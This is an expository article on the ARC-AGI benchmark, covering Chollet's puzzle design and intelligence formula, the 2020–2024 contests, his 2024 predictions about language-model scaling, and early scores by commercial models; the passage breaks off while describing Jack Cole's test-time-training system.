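# The ARC-AGI benchmark as a test of whether scaling language models leads to general intelligence

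## What the ARC puzzles are and what they were built to measure (2019 to 2023)

ARC-AGI is a series of abstract puzzles that François Chollet built to test whether an AI system can learn something new from a few examples. He argued that language models would not gain this ability just by getting larger. Systems built on language models have since solved most of the puzzles, and people disagree about whether those results refute his argument and whether he changed his criterion after seeing the scores.

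Chollet was a software engineer at Google, known for the deep-learning library Keras, when he published the first set of puzzles in November 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). It was renamed ARC-AGI in 2024, after artificial general intelligence (AGI), and is now called ARC-AGI-1 because harder versions followed in March 2025 and March 2026. For about five years it was unusual among AI benchmarks because most adults could do the puzzles and almost no program could. That is no longer true of the first version. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, reports a best score above 96%.

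### One puzzle, worked through

In an invented puzzle, simpler than most real ARC puzzles, the solver sees two demonstration pairs, each with an input grid and an output grid.

In the first pair, the input is a four-by-four black grid with a red cell at the top of the first column and a grey cell in the second row of the third column. In the output, the red cell is at the bottom of the first column and the grey cell has not moved. The second pair is also four by four, and its input has a red cell at the top of the second column and a grey cell two rows below it. In the output, the red cell has moved down one row and rests on the grey one.

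One pair fits several rules. Red cells might move to the bottom row, move down three rows, or fall until something stops them. The other pair rules out the first two, so red cells fall until something stops them, and grey cells stay put.

The test input is a five-by-five grid. Red cells fill the top two rows of the fourth column, with nothing below them. The first column has a red cell at the top and a grey cell at the bottom. In the correct answer, the red cells in the fourth column are in the bottom two rows, and the red cell in the first column is in row four, resting on the grey cell in row five.

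Neither demonstration had two red cells in one column. A person stacks them without thinking about it, because solid things do not pass through one another. A program that had learned only "red stops at the floor or at grey" would drop both cells into the same place and score zero, despite getting 24 of the 25 cells right.

The real puzzles work the same way. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced them, with grids of any size up to 30 by 30 and ten colours. Each puzzle has a few demonstration pairs (about three on average) and usually one test input. The solver must build the output grid from scratch, including working out its size, and every cell must be correct. Chollet allowed three attempts at each test input, but the current rules allow two.

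People find this easy, but measurements of how well they do vary. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded to run contests on the puzzles, gives an average of about 30 seconds a task. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, reports that two people solved 97% and 98% of the hidden tasks, but acknowledges that the organisation had not tested a wider group on those tasks under consistent conditions. Vahdati and colleagues cite a New York University study in which the average paid crowd worker solved 77% of a set of public tasks. "Human level" on ARC-AGI-1 might therefore mean 77% or 98%, and whether a machine that scores between the two has reached it depends on which figure is used.

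The 2019 collection has 1,000 tasks. Chollet released 400 for training and 400 for evaluation, and kept 200 hidden so that neither a program nor its programmers could prepare for them. Later accounts of the hidden tasks differ slightly. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, Pfister and Jud (2025) of Lab42, the Swiss institute that hosted two of the contests, describe two hidden sets, one that contests have used since 2020 and another that nobody has touched. Chollet and colleagues mention a private set of 100 tasks for contests and a semi-private set of 100 more, added in mid-2024 for testing commercial models. Those models run on their companies' machines, so testers have to send the tasks there, after which the tasks are no longer strictly secret.

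Scores on the different sets are not interchangeable, because the public evaluation tasks have generally been easier than the private ones.

### Core knowledge

A puzzle without words still takes something for granted. Chollet wanted his puzzles to assume only what every person brings to them, and he took his list from developmental psychology, chiefly from Elizabeth Spelke's work on what infants grasp before anyone teaches them. It has four parts:

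- objects and elementary physics: things hold together, go on existing, and block one another when they touch;
- agents and goals: some things move in order to get somewhere;
- small numbers: counting, comparing, adding and taking away;
- elementary geometry and topology: inside and outside, lines, symmetry, rotation.

The falling-cells puzzle mainly requires knowledge of objects. Another puzzle might require finding the most common colour or filling in the missing half of a symmetrical pattern.

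The puzzles exclude language and anything specific to one culture. ARC Prize explains on its website that written English would disadvantage any system that had not trained on large amounts of text, and any person who did not know English. The restriction also helps with measurement, because if all test-takers start with the same small stock of knowledge, differences in their scores must come from something other than knowledge.

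Pfister and Jud point out that Chollet's list of core knowledge leaves out the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, though several ARC tasks use them. Some tasks also use multiplication, presumably because it can be derived from addition. But division can be derived too, and prime numbers from division, and at some point the derived concepts go beyond what infants know. Without a clear limit on core knowledge, nobody can say exactly how much a solver had to know beforehand, and Chollet's whole argument for the test depends on that quantity.

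### Skill, intelligence and the formula

AI researchers would name a task that seemed to require intelligence, such as chess, Go or translation. Once a program could do the task, people would decide that it had not required intelligence after all. According to Pfister and Jud, Chollet explains this apparent change of standard by saying that people had used "intelligence" to mean both skill at a particular task and the ability to become good at tasks one has not met before. He calls only the second intelligence. A chess program has skill at chess, but the intelligence that produced it belonged to its programmers.

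Skill alone is therefore weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet wrote that developers can "buy" unlimited skill by building knowledge of the task into the system or by feeding it enough training data. A program that stored a good reply to every chess position it would ever meet would play superbly without having learned anything. A test of intelligence therefore has to account for how much built-in knowledge and training data a system needed to acquire its skill. The test also has to be new to both the system and its developers, since otherwise the developers may have solved it themselves and built in the solution.

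Chollet turned this into a formula. The full version averages over many tasks and many possible courses of training, and it weights each task by how much the person measuring cares about it. What a single task contributes comes down to this:

**skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)**

Skill is how well the system ends up doing the task. The other three terms come from algorithmic information theory, in which a thing's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

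*Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution that training leaves uncovered. It depends on how much one would have to add to the shortest program that does best on the training situations to get a program that handles the real task. The difficulty is zero if nothing needs to be added and close to one if the training solution is no help at all.

*Priors* are the share of the solution that the system contained before it was given the task. *Experience* is the information about the solution that it gained afterward. Only new and relevant information counts, so a thousand copies of one example add no more than one copy.

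Suppose systems A and B both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task, and the generalization difficulty is 0.5 for each. A began with priors of 0.1 and needed experience worth 0.1, while B began with priors of 0.3 and needed experience worth 0.5. A's score is then 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 2, and B's is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.5. By Chollet's measure, A is four times as intelligent as B on this task, although an ordinary leaderboard would show them tied.

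If B's training puzzles resembled the test puzzles so closely that a perfect solution to the training puzzles would almost solve the test puzzles too, the generalization difficulty would drop to 0.1. B's figure would also fall to 0.1, even though its skill would still be 0.8.

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given result. ARC is a substitute for that calculation. It tries to keep the denominator small and about equal for every solver by allowing only core knowledge as priors and only a few demonstrations as experience, so that the score in the numerator is a rough guide to the whole fraction. *PotARCin* (2026), a later evaluation that uses the same tasks, applies the terms to a single puzzle by treating the demonstrations as the experience and the rule that the solver infers from them as the skill. All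 this holds only if the solver has not already practised on thousands of similar puzzles. An ordinary person meets that condition, but a program may not.

The formula does not count computation, an omission that became important later. Chollet noted that one could also ask how much computing, time, energy or risk learning involves, but he chose to measure information. If a system needed a month of continuous calculation to extract a rule from two examples, the time would not lower its score. By 2026, according to Vahdati and colleagues, the benchmark treated computational cost as part of what it measures. This addition to the 2019 formula may well be sensible.

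Critics have mostly found Chollet's definition of intelligence useful but too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in the form of a dialogue, welcomes efficiency at acquiring skills as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, warns that if the definition is tied too tightly to one class of puzzle, the benchmark ends up measuring aptitude for that class. Chollet can answer that the definition applies to any set of tasks and that ARC is only one attempt to put it to work. That is true, but it doesn't defend the benchmark, since someone can accept the definition and still think that coloured grids are a poor way to measure skill and efficiency.

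### What a human-level solver would show

Chollet sketched how a machine might solve the puzzles as well as people do. Somebody would write a small programming language that could express any ARC rule, with core knowledge as its vocabulary. The machine would generate candidate programs in that language, keep the ones that turn every demonstration input into the right output, and submit the answers from the three simplest or most likely programs. This is program synthesis, which means building a new procedure for a task from smaller parts rather than recalling a stored one. Chollet thought it was the best way for researchers to approach ARC.

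He suggested that people could program a human-level solver by showing it a handful of examples. It would handle a wide range of tasks that normally take human-like fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason through an unfamiliar problem without help from stored knowledge. He supported this with an analogy to human intelligence tests, which resemble ARC and whose scores predict how well a person will do at many other things.

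The analogy is weaker than it sounds, because a correlation among humans, who all have the same kind of brain, may not hold for a program written or trained for this particular test. Chollet seems to have recognized this. He called his claims "highly speculative" and said they "may well prove fully incorrect", especially if the puzzles turned out to have shortcuts that need no intelligence. He compared them to the AI pioneer Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress at chess would bring progress in thinking generally. Chollet's claims were also only about a useful, teachable machine, which is a good deal less than an AGI.

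He also listed five weaknesses of the benchmark, and they deserve attention because later critics rediscovered most of them.

Chollet's formula included a term for how much generalization a task demands, but he had never estimated it for any puzzle. The claim that the evaluation tasks required substantial generalization beyond the training tasks therefore rested on his own judgement.

No one had established the test's validity either, in the psychologists' sense that a score predicts performance at something other than the test. This is probably the most serious of the five admissions, because without established validity a high score is evidence only of skill at ARC, and any broader ability has to be inferred.

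A thousand tasks might also be too few and share too many ideas, and a program might exploit the overlap. Chollet's remedy was to hold public contests, since he reasoned that competitors would soon find any shortcut.

Chollet also thought the scoring, which was all or nothing on each task, was too coarse and too closed. He preferred a format in which the solver could keep asking for new inputs, propose an answer to each and be told whether it was right. Its score would depend on how much feedback it needed to work out the rule. No such version existed in 2019. But his call for interaction in the original paper is evidence against the suspicion that the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, were improvised in response to embarrassing scores, though his proposal was much simpler than the games.

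The last weakness concerned core knowledge. Psychologists might have the list of innate notions wrong, and even if they have it right, the puzzles might not capture it properly.

### Scaling, and the two claims about it

Chollet was writing about machine learning in general, not language models specifically. As far as he knew, no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, could make any progress on the puzzles. GPT-3, the OpenAI system that made scaling famous, came out in 2020, some months after his paper. His predictions about language models in particular date from June 2024.

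A language model is a neural network that produces text, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Pre-training is the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of writing. *ARC-AGI-3* traces scaling back to the Transformer, a network design from 2017. Developers found that Transformers kept performing better when they added data and computing power and changed nothing else. Scaling was the dominant approach to AGI from 2019 to 2024.

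A system can also use computing power while it is answering a question, either to reason at length or to make many separate attempts. This is called test-time compute. In 2022 researchers found that language models reasoned better when prompted to write out intermediate steps, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. A reasoning model is a language model trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, so that it writes a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3, both from late 2024, were early examples. Test-time training changes the model itself by adjusting its weights on the demonstration pairs of the puzzle it is about to answer.

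People often use the word "scaling" for two different claims. The **strong scaling claim** is that training larger models of the same kind on more data is enough to reach general intelligence. The **weak scaling claim** is that more compute, whether used for training, reinforcement learning or answering, keeps producing more general ability, with new methods added along the way.

The strong claim is easier to test. Researchers can keep the method fixed, make the model bigger, and see whether it gets better at puzzles it has not seen. The weak claim allows "new methods added along the way", which could cover nearly anything, so a sceptic can fairly ask what result would count against it. Failure by large pre-trained models would count against the strong claim but not the weak one. The weak claim predicts success by a system that combines a pre-trained model with reinforcement learning and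 heavy test-time compute. How much that success would support the strong claim depends on which of these components produced it.

### The contests of 2020 to 2023

Chollet's plan to let competitors hunt for shortcuts went ahead almost at once. In the spring of 2020 Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, ran the Abstraction and Reasoning Challenge, with $20,000 in prizes. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the contest drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks.

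The winning method was brute-force program search. Its author had hand-written a library of small grid operations, such as cropping to an object, reflecting and recolouring. The program tried chains of these operations until it found some that reproduced every demonstration pair, then applied them to the test input. A computer can search short chains quickly, but each extra step in the rule multiplies the work. With 100 operations, for example, there would be 10,000 chains of length two, a million of length three and 100 million of length four.

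This design is close to the one Chollet had sketched. It generates programs from core-knowledge pieces and checks them against the demonstrations, but it lacks the intelligent part, a way to judge which programs are worth trying. Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*, a commentary on the contest, says the organisers were confident that nobody would solve even 20 of the 100 hidden tasks. The winner solved 21. The commentary also criticises the contest for ranking entrants on those 100 tasks throughout, with no separate set for the final result.

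Chollet and colleagues, who run the benchmark, later reported that 49% of the private tasks were solved by at least one team in 2020, mostly with variations on the same brute-force search. No single program came near that figure, and pooling hundreds of entries counts some lucky solutions. Even so, the result suggests that about half of the hidden test could be solved by a method its designers regard as having nothing to do with intelligence. They also worry that the contest scores leaked information about the hidden tasks. Every contest from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 tasks, and competitors received about 10,000 scores on them over those years. Each score reveals very little, but a team that repeatedly changes its program and keeps the changes that raise its score slowly fits the program to those particular tasks.

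Language models did far worse than search at first. GPT-3, a very large neural network, solved none of the public tasks, while the contest winner solved 20% of the private ones, which are generally harder. But neither result showed much of the ability to learn from examples that Chollet wanted to measure, since the winning program used a hand-written library and a search loop that did not learn anything.

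Lab42 ran two more contests, the ARCathons of 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. Progress was slow. Pfister and Jud give 30% as the highest score in these contests, while Chollet and colleagues put the best results up to early 2024 at around 34%. They contrast this with the growth of base language models (those with only pre-training), which developers scaled up by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024.

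These two numbers are weaker evidence against the strong scaling claim than they seem. The contests ran offline, on hidden tasks that could not leave the organisers' machines. The largest commercial models were therefore never eligible to enter, and the 34% score reflects what small programs could do.

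## What Chollet predicted in June 2024 and what he said would change his mind

In June 2024 the record on the private tasks was still 34%, and Chollet and Mike Knoop offered more than $1 million in prizes to see whether anyone could do much better. In two long interviews from that month, Chollet explained why he did not expect larger language models to do so. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him on 11 June, the day the contest opened, for *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Patel, a podcaster, argued the side of his friends who expect scaling to lead to AGI. The physicist Sean Carroll interviewed Chollet shortly before the launch and mostly agreed with him, so Chollet had more room to explain his theory.

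### Retrieving programs and writing them

The theory starts from how a language model represents text. The model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Training arranges these positions so that tokens with related meanings lie close together. In Word2vec, an older and much simpler system, adding the same fixed step to the positions of different singular nouns led to their plurals. Chollet thinks of such a step as a very small program, because it takes in a word and returns a changed one.

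A large language model has far more complicated programs of this kind, such as one that turns a paragraph into verse. It learns them because its training text is far too large to store line by line in a fixed number of weights, so it has to find patterns it can reuse. Chollet told Carroll that a model ends up with millions of these programs. Given a request, the model retrieves the program that fits best and applies it. It can also blend programs. For example, a model that can write like a pirate and like Shakespeare can write like a Shakespearean pirate, even if there were none in its training text.

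According to Chollet, a language model cannot build a new program when none of its stored ones fits. He gave Patel the example of the Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. He said that language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, but failed at a shift of nine. Anyone who understood the cipher would find nine no harder than three. With Carroll, he used the well-known trick question of whether a kilogram of steel is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. When someone changed the question to two kilograms of feathers, an early version of ChatGPT still answered that the steel and the feathers weighed the same.

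These are anecdotes, and developers had already fixed the feathers question by the time he told the story. Chollet said they had fixed it by training the model on that question, and that a small change to some other familiar puzzle would still make it fail. That may have been true, but it makes the theory hard to refute with ordinary questions, because any correct answer can be explained by saying the model had stored the right program, and any wrong answer by saying it hadn't. Outsiders cannot search the training data to check. ARC was meant to avoid this problem by using hidden tasks that were designed to be new.

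Chollet also pointed out to Patel that the solution to any ARC task is an extremely simple Python program. If language models could build new programs at all, they should be able to build these. They did badly on ARC, so he concluded that they were only retrieving. The argument is valid, but it depends on the bad scores. If a language model solved ARC without having practised on similar puzzles, Chollet would lose his best evidence that language models only retrieve, but this would not prove that the model was an AGI.

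### Why scaling would pay off without leading to AGI

If the theory is right, training a larger model on more text adds programs to the store and makes the model useful for more things, but doesn't enable it to write new ones. Chollet compared a language model to GitHub, the website where programmers share code, and intelligence to a programmer. A programmer knows far less code than GitHub contains but can write new code, which GitHub couldn't do however much code people added to it.

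Chollet told Patel he had been saying for years that scaling up deep learning "will keep paying off" but that it will not lead to AGI. He expected larger models to do better on most benchmarks, because he thought most benchmarks rewarded memory. He also accepted that they might automate many jobs, as long as the work didn't change much. A good result on a law exam or a school mathematics test was therefore not evidence against his view.

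Chollet was less consistent about whether larger models generalise better. He said that scaling did not increase a model's intelligence "one bit", and that GPT-4 generalised no better than its predecessors. But he also agreed that larger models learn new patterns from fewer examples, and that having to compress their knowledge gives them some real ability to generalise. He replied "I think so" when Patel suggested that language models were at the early end of a spectrum.

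Patel then asked why more compression would not produce more generalisation until it reached the human level. Chollet answered that a neural network is a continuous curve fitted to data and generalises only to situations close to that data. To generalise further, he wanted program search, the method that had won the 2020 contest. Search can learn a rule from one or two examples but needs an enormous amount of computation, whereas training a network uses computation efficiently but needs many examples. He expected progress to come from a hybrid that was mostly search, with neural networks suggesting which programs to try.

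*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chollet had already described such a system in detail in a talk in November 2020. So if a hybrid of this kind solved ARC, he could fairly say he had expected it.

### The case for scaling

Patel first suggested that language models might have trouble seeing the puzzles, because they get a string of digits where a person sees a coloured grid. A person would struggle with the digits too, and models that could process images directly might do much better. Chollet replied that the grids are small, with only ten symbols, and that a language model trained on some ARC tasks has no difficulty with slight variations of them. This shows that a model can read a grid when it already knows the rule, but it doesn't quite show that the digits are no handicap when the model has to discover the rule, as the test requires.

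Patel's best counterexample came from Google, whose researchers had given the Gemini 1.5 model a dictionary and a grammar book for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers. The model could then translate into that language, which looks a lot like learning something new from a small amount of material. Chollet first said that if models could really do this, they would do well on ARC. When Patel raised the example again, Chollet said he assumed the model had found a suitable template somewhere in its vast training data. He gave no evidence for this, and it was probably his weakest answer, because he could use the same assumption to explain away nearly any success.

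They also argued about the word "memorisation". Patel complained that nobody says a child has memorised algebra, so it seemed unfair to say it of a model with the same skill. Chollet agreed that much of what people learn at school is memorisation and that people never rely on pure reasoning, but he said they can also cope when the situation changes. If the world never changed, he said, evolution could have hard-wired all our behaviour, as it has for many insects, and we wouldn't need intelligence. Patel asked when a company would notice that its new remote programmer was a language model. Chollet said probably on the first day, and predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years.

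Patel's most important objection was that the scaling enthusiasts he knew did not hold the view Chollet was attacking. They agreed that scale was not enough, and they expected developers to add test-time compute and reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning. They thought this would be fairly straightforward and happen within a couple of years, because pre-training had already given the models most of what they needed. The reasoning models that OpenAI began to release three months later fit this description of the added methods well.

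Chollet agreed that the addition was necessary but disputed that it was a detail. "It is everything," he said. He thought scaling up the memory was the easy part, while the part that reasons was hard and not at all obvious. When Patel repeated the enthusiasts' forecast, Chollet called it an empirical question and said "we'll see".

Chollet was attacking the strong scaling claim, and Patel's friends were defending something close to the weak one. Both sides thought that a system that worked through each new problem would beat one that answered straight from memory. They disagreed about how hard it would be to build such a system on top of a language model. A quick success would favour Patel's friends on that question, even if the successful system looked like the hybrid Chollet wanted.

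### What he predicted, what he would accept and what he ruled out

Patel twice asked Chollet what he would conclude if a model scored 80% within a year, and also asked what would change his mind. Chollet's answers are spread over an hour and a half, and people who quote one usually leave out the others.

| Time in the interview | What Chollet said | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0:02 | He is "pretty skeptical" that a language model will reach 80% within a year, though it could happen. | Prediction |
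| 0:02 | If one does, it matters how. A model that has trained on millions of similar puzzles is still using memory. | Exclusion |
| 0:03 | He would change his mind if he saw a "critical mass" of cases in which a model adapts on the fly to a task that is new relative to its training data. | Criterion |
| 0:38 | If a multimodal model reaches 80% within a year, are we on track for AGI? "Quite possibly, yes." | Criterion |
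| 0:39 | The model must not have trained on information that explicitly tries to anticipate the test set. | Exclusion |
| 0:44 | Scaling up deep learning will keep paying off and will not lead to AGI. | Prediction |
| 1:25 | A solution that doesn't brute-force the space of possible tasks would probably be a huge milestone, but not necessarily AGI in itself. | Limit on what a solution would show |
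| 1:28 | The winners will be those who merge deep learning with program search. | Prediction |
| 1:28 | Adding a code interpreter, which lets a model run the programs it writes, is legitimate. | Permission |
| 1:28 | Generating millions of practice puzzles in the hope that some resemble the hidden ones is cheating. | Exclusion |

Patel suggested the 80% figure. Chollet accepted it in answer to a hypothetical question and began to qualify it in his next sentence. The phrase "critical mass" was Chollet's own. It would be unfair to hold him to the number without the conditions, but he did agree to it freely.

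About two minutes into the interview, Chollet raised the question of how a model had reached its score. This was six months before OpenAI announced o3, so if he later asked the same question about o3, he was not inventing a new requirement.

His "quite possibly" is compatible with his remark that a solution would be only a milestone, since a system can be on the way to AGI without having reached it. The remark is harder to reconcile with what he told Carroll in the same month. He said that a system able to build a correct program for a novel problem, efficiently and from a few examples, would have general intelligence, and that ARC was all about this ability. He told Patel that solving ARC meant being able to build a program from two or three examples, and that this might not be AGI. Presumably he meant any novel problem when speaking to Carroll and coloured grids when speaking to Patel.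 If so, a system could pass ARC and still lack the general ability, as critics of the benchmark have argued.

### What he left open

Chollet never defined a language model. He described one as a frozen curve that retrieves stored programs, which fits a model that has only had pre-training and answers immediately, but doesn't obviously fit one that writes out thousands of words of reasoning, tries several approaches and abandons the ones that fail. He told Carroll that language models could not search, and that a hybrid of a language model and a symbolic search system might be capable of invention. He didn't say how much a developer could add to a language model before it became a hybrid. If any language model that could search counted as a hybrid, no score could refute what he had said about language models, though he can't have meant anything quite that strict, because he allowed a code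 interpreter.

This gap matters less for the "critical mass" criterion, which he said applied to any AI technique. A system that met it would be on the path to AGI, whatever people called it, though they could still disagree about whether scaling was the reason.

He also tried out several rules on how much ARC practice a model could have. He first asked for a model trained only on core knowledge, then changed this to a ban on anything explicitly meant to anticipate the test. Near the end of the interview, Patel pointed out that contestants would have to start from models made for language and do some fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) for them to work with grids at all. Chollet agreed, but said that surely nobody needed tens of millions of tasks.

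So the 400 public training tasks are acceptable, since Chollet made them for this purpose, and tens of millions of generated puzzles are not. The limit between those two cases is unclear. Chollet and colleagues mention a collection of 400,000 extra ARC-like puzzles that one research group released in 2024. The organisers gave that group's paper first prize, so they evidently did not consider generating that many puzzles disqualifying, at least for a paper. The word "explicitly" is also a problem because it refers to the developers' intent. Chollet noted that commercial models had trained on the public ARC tasks only because the tasks were on GitHub. An outsider has no good way to tell such an accident from deliberate preparation.

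Test-time training was another awkward case, and the best system of the day, a small language model by the researcher Jack Cole, already relied on it. Chollet told Patel that such a model would score 1% or 2% without it. He regarded test-time training as real learning, called it a form of program synthesis, and said that ordinary language models lacked it. By that account, Cole's success supported Chollet's view that frozen models cannot adapt. But Chollet also called Cole's work a branch of language-model research and cited it as proof that language models could do quite well on ARC.

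The same system fits the weak scaling claim well, because test-time training is a new method that uses more computation on a pre-trained model, but it does not support the strong claim, because the model was tiny and most of the gain came from that new step. Chollet did not say which claim a high score from such a system would bear on.

Chollet set no limit on cost. He asked for models that pick up new skills "efficiently", but he explained this to Patel as needing very little data, consistent with his 2019 formula. He thought program search was the way forward even though he described it as extremely wasteful of computation. Nothing he said that day would have ruled out a model that scored 80% at great expense.

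Nobody specified which set of tasks the 80% referred to. Commercial models were still not allowed on the hidden tasks, and Chollet mentioned only a plan to build a server where people could test those models. He did not say how many cases would make a "critical mass", and whether a task is new to a model depends on training data that companies do not publish. The 80% figure was the only part of what he said that outsiders could easily check, which is probably why people remember it.

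### The contest

ARC Prize's announcement (2024) went further than Chollet did in the interview. Under the heading that progress towards AGI had stalled, the organisers wrote that more scale "will not enable LLMs to learn new skills" and that AI needed new architectures or algorithms that let systems learn at test time. They also placed a solution to ARC "on the critical path towards AGI", which sounds bolder than "quite possibly" but means much the same. A new way of training a language model might count as a new algorithm, so this requirement is much easier to meet than one for something other than a language model.

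The grand prize was $500,000 for the first team to score at least 85% on the 100 private tasks. Another $100,000 was available whether or not anyone reached 85%, half of it for the top scores and half for the best paper. Chollet and colleagues give the other rules:

- a program had 12 hours for all 100 tasks, or about seven minutes each;
- it ran on a single P100, an old graphics processor that Patel put at roughly a tenth of the speed of the H100s then in use;
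- it had no internet access;
- winners had to publish their code.

Knoop called 85% the lower bound of the human average, and Chollet said average people had scored about that. Patel doubted that the crowd workers in the sample were average and wanted someone to repeat the measurement. The New York University figure of 77% on public tasks suggests he was right to ask for this, although if that figure is right, the 85% threshold was too high, not too low.

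The hardware limits mattered more. Chollet told Carroll that the processor had room for a language model with around eight billion parameters (weights), and the leading commercial models were much bigger. So this contest, like the earlier ones, could not show what the largest models could do. Patel said so, and Chollet told him he was "entirely right" that their ability was an open question. Knoop added that if someone got 50% with a closed model, the organisers would probably allow more computation in the contest.

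The organisers later addressed part of the problem by adding a second leaderboard for commercial models. According to Chollet and colleagues, entrants could spend up to $10,000 on access to these models, compared with about $10 of computation in the main contest. The second leaderboard had no grand prize, but it was a much better test of scaling than the main contest.

The prize money made the benchmark famous. In *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that most people in AI had barely heard of ARC before the contest. This weakens the argument based on slow progress in earlier years, which may have been partly due to lack of interest. Chollet told Patel that the big companies had tried the puzzles and kept quiet about their bad results, but he gave no details.

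### Other statements before o3

Chollet made his most categorical statement about scaling in the conversation with Carroll, where he said that no existing technology would produce intelligence if developers simply scaled it. He said AGI required a new invention, but he did not conclude that it was far away. Nobody could say when the invention would come, and it might be the following year, perhaps even prompted by the contest.

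He also told Carroll that language models had been on a plateau since the previous year because developers had run out of new text to train on. He predicted that GPT-5 would probably come out at the end of 2024 and would be a big disappointment, not meaningfully better than GPT-4, a forecast he did not repeat to Patel. This is hard to reconcile with the promise that scaling would keep improving models, unless he thought there was nothing left to scale. The forecast is also hard to score because OpenAI did not release a model called GPT-5 until August 2025. By then its models also relied on reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so a comparison with GPT-4 would not isolate the effect of more pre-training.

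Chollet held the same position in a keynote lecture in August 2024. According to *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a summary of the lecture, he argued that language models had improved in some of their weak areas only because people had patched individual failures by hand. He said this would not scale because every fix needed new labour.

The organisers became more confident in September. ARC Prize (2024) announced that the benchmark remained unbeaten after three months, raised the grand prize to $600,000, and described the contest as an attempt to disprove its own hypothesis that AGI needed new ideas. The best score was now 46%. The organisers wrote that current approaches, including "newly released models that emulate human reasoning", were insufficient to beat the benchmark. They had published results for o1, which OpenAI had just released. They took the failure of these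 approaches as evidence that Chollet's definition of intelligence was correct.

This position is easier to refute than anything Chollet said in June. The organisers treated reasoning models as a fair test and counted their failure in favour of the theory. If a later reasoning model succeeded, that would have to count against the theory, unless there was some other reason to set the result aside. The statement came from the organisation, though, and Chollet may not have written it.

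By December, Chollet and his colleagues were more cautious about what a high score would mean. They wrote that any method based on search will score higher with more computation, so a score means little unless the computing budget is known. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, had used GPT-4o to write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. Chollet and his colleagues estimated that a similar approach could reach 85% if it tried about 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. They also expected every leading AI system to adopt program synthesis or similar search methods within one to two years.

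If that much money was enough to reach 85%, doing so would not require a new idea, and the grand prize threshold would be meaningful only under the contest's limits on computation. Chollet did not give this warning in the June interview. The warning would help his case if it came before o3, because cost became a large part of the argument about that model. The report first appeared on 5 December, about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, but the revised text is dated 9 January 2025. The revision alone therefore cannot prove that he and his colleagues had added cost to the test before they saw o3's score.

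## Language-model scores before o3, June to December 2024

The best official score on hidden ARC tasks rose to 55.5% between the June interview and 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3. Commercial language models did badly when testers asked them directly for the answer. The higher scores came from people who had these models write and test large numbers of programs, or who trained much smaller models on each puzzle before having them answer it.

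### GPT-4o and o1 on their own

On 13 September 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* compared five commercial models. Each model got the same plain prompt and had no extra software to improve its answers.

| Model | Minutes per task | Semi-private tasks | Public evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 4.2 | 18% | 21.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 14% | 21% |
| o1-mini | 3.0 | 9.5% | 12.8% |
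| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 5% | 9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 1.1 | 4.5% | 8% |

Every model did worse on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones. The public tasks may be easier, or the models may have seen some of them in training.

The reasoning model o1-preview scored 13 points higher than GPT-4o on the semi-private tasks. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, scored only four points lower than o1-preview and took less than a tenth of the time. There were only 100 tasks, so the four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

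The full version of o1 came out on 5 December. *OpenAI's o3*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, quotes a list by Mike Knoop that gives o1 32% at its high setting and o1 Pro, a more expensive version, about 50%. The list doesn't specify which set of tasks each score comes from. Its 5% for GPT-4o is a semi-private score and its 21% for o1-preview is a public one, which makes the improvement between them look bigger than it was. The scores for the full o1 are therefore hard to compare with earlier ones, though even a rough 50% would be a large improvement in three months.

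ARC Prize thought o1 did better than GPT-4o because it wrote out intermediate steps. In the organisers' view, a model that answers at once can only reapply a stored program, while one that works in steps can combine parts of several, which "genuinely unlocks greater generalization". This was a concession, since in June Chollet had described language models as only retrieving programs. They thought o1 had gone from memorising answers to memorising ways of reasoning, and they still expected it and similar systems to struggle with problems that needed entirely new reasoning.

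In the same post, three months before o3, the organisers were already asking for comparisons of efficiency, and they gave the same estimate of 100 million programs per puzzle that they later used in their December report. The January revision of that report therefore doesn't matter much.

### Jack Cole's system

The best system in June belonged to Jack Cole, who worked with Mohamed Osman in a team called MindsAI. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) describes a later version, which starts from LongT5, an openly available language model. Patel said that Cole's model had 240 million parameters and that the leading commercial models were about a thousand times bigger.

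The system works like this:

1. It turns the puzzle into text, writing each grid row by row with a digit for each colour. The model answers with a grid, because Cole and Osman got worse results when they had it write code.
2. Long before the test, the model trains on language tasks, computer code and generated puzzles. Chollet told Patel that there were millions of these puzzles. Some generators make them by choosing functions at random from a small programming language for grids, and the model has to name the functions as well as draw the answer.
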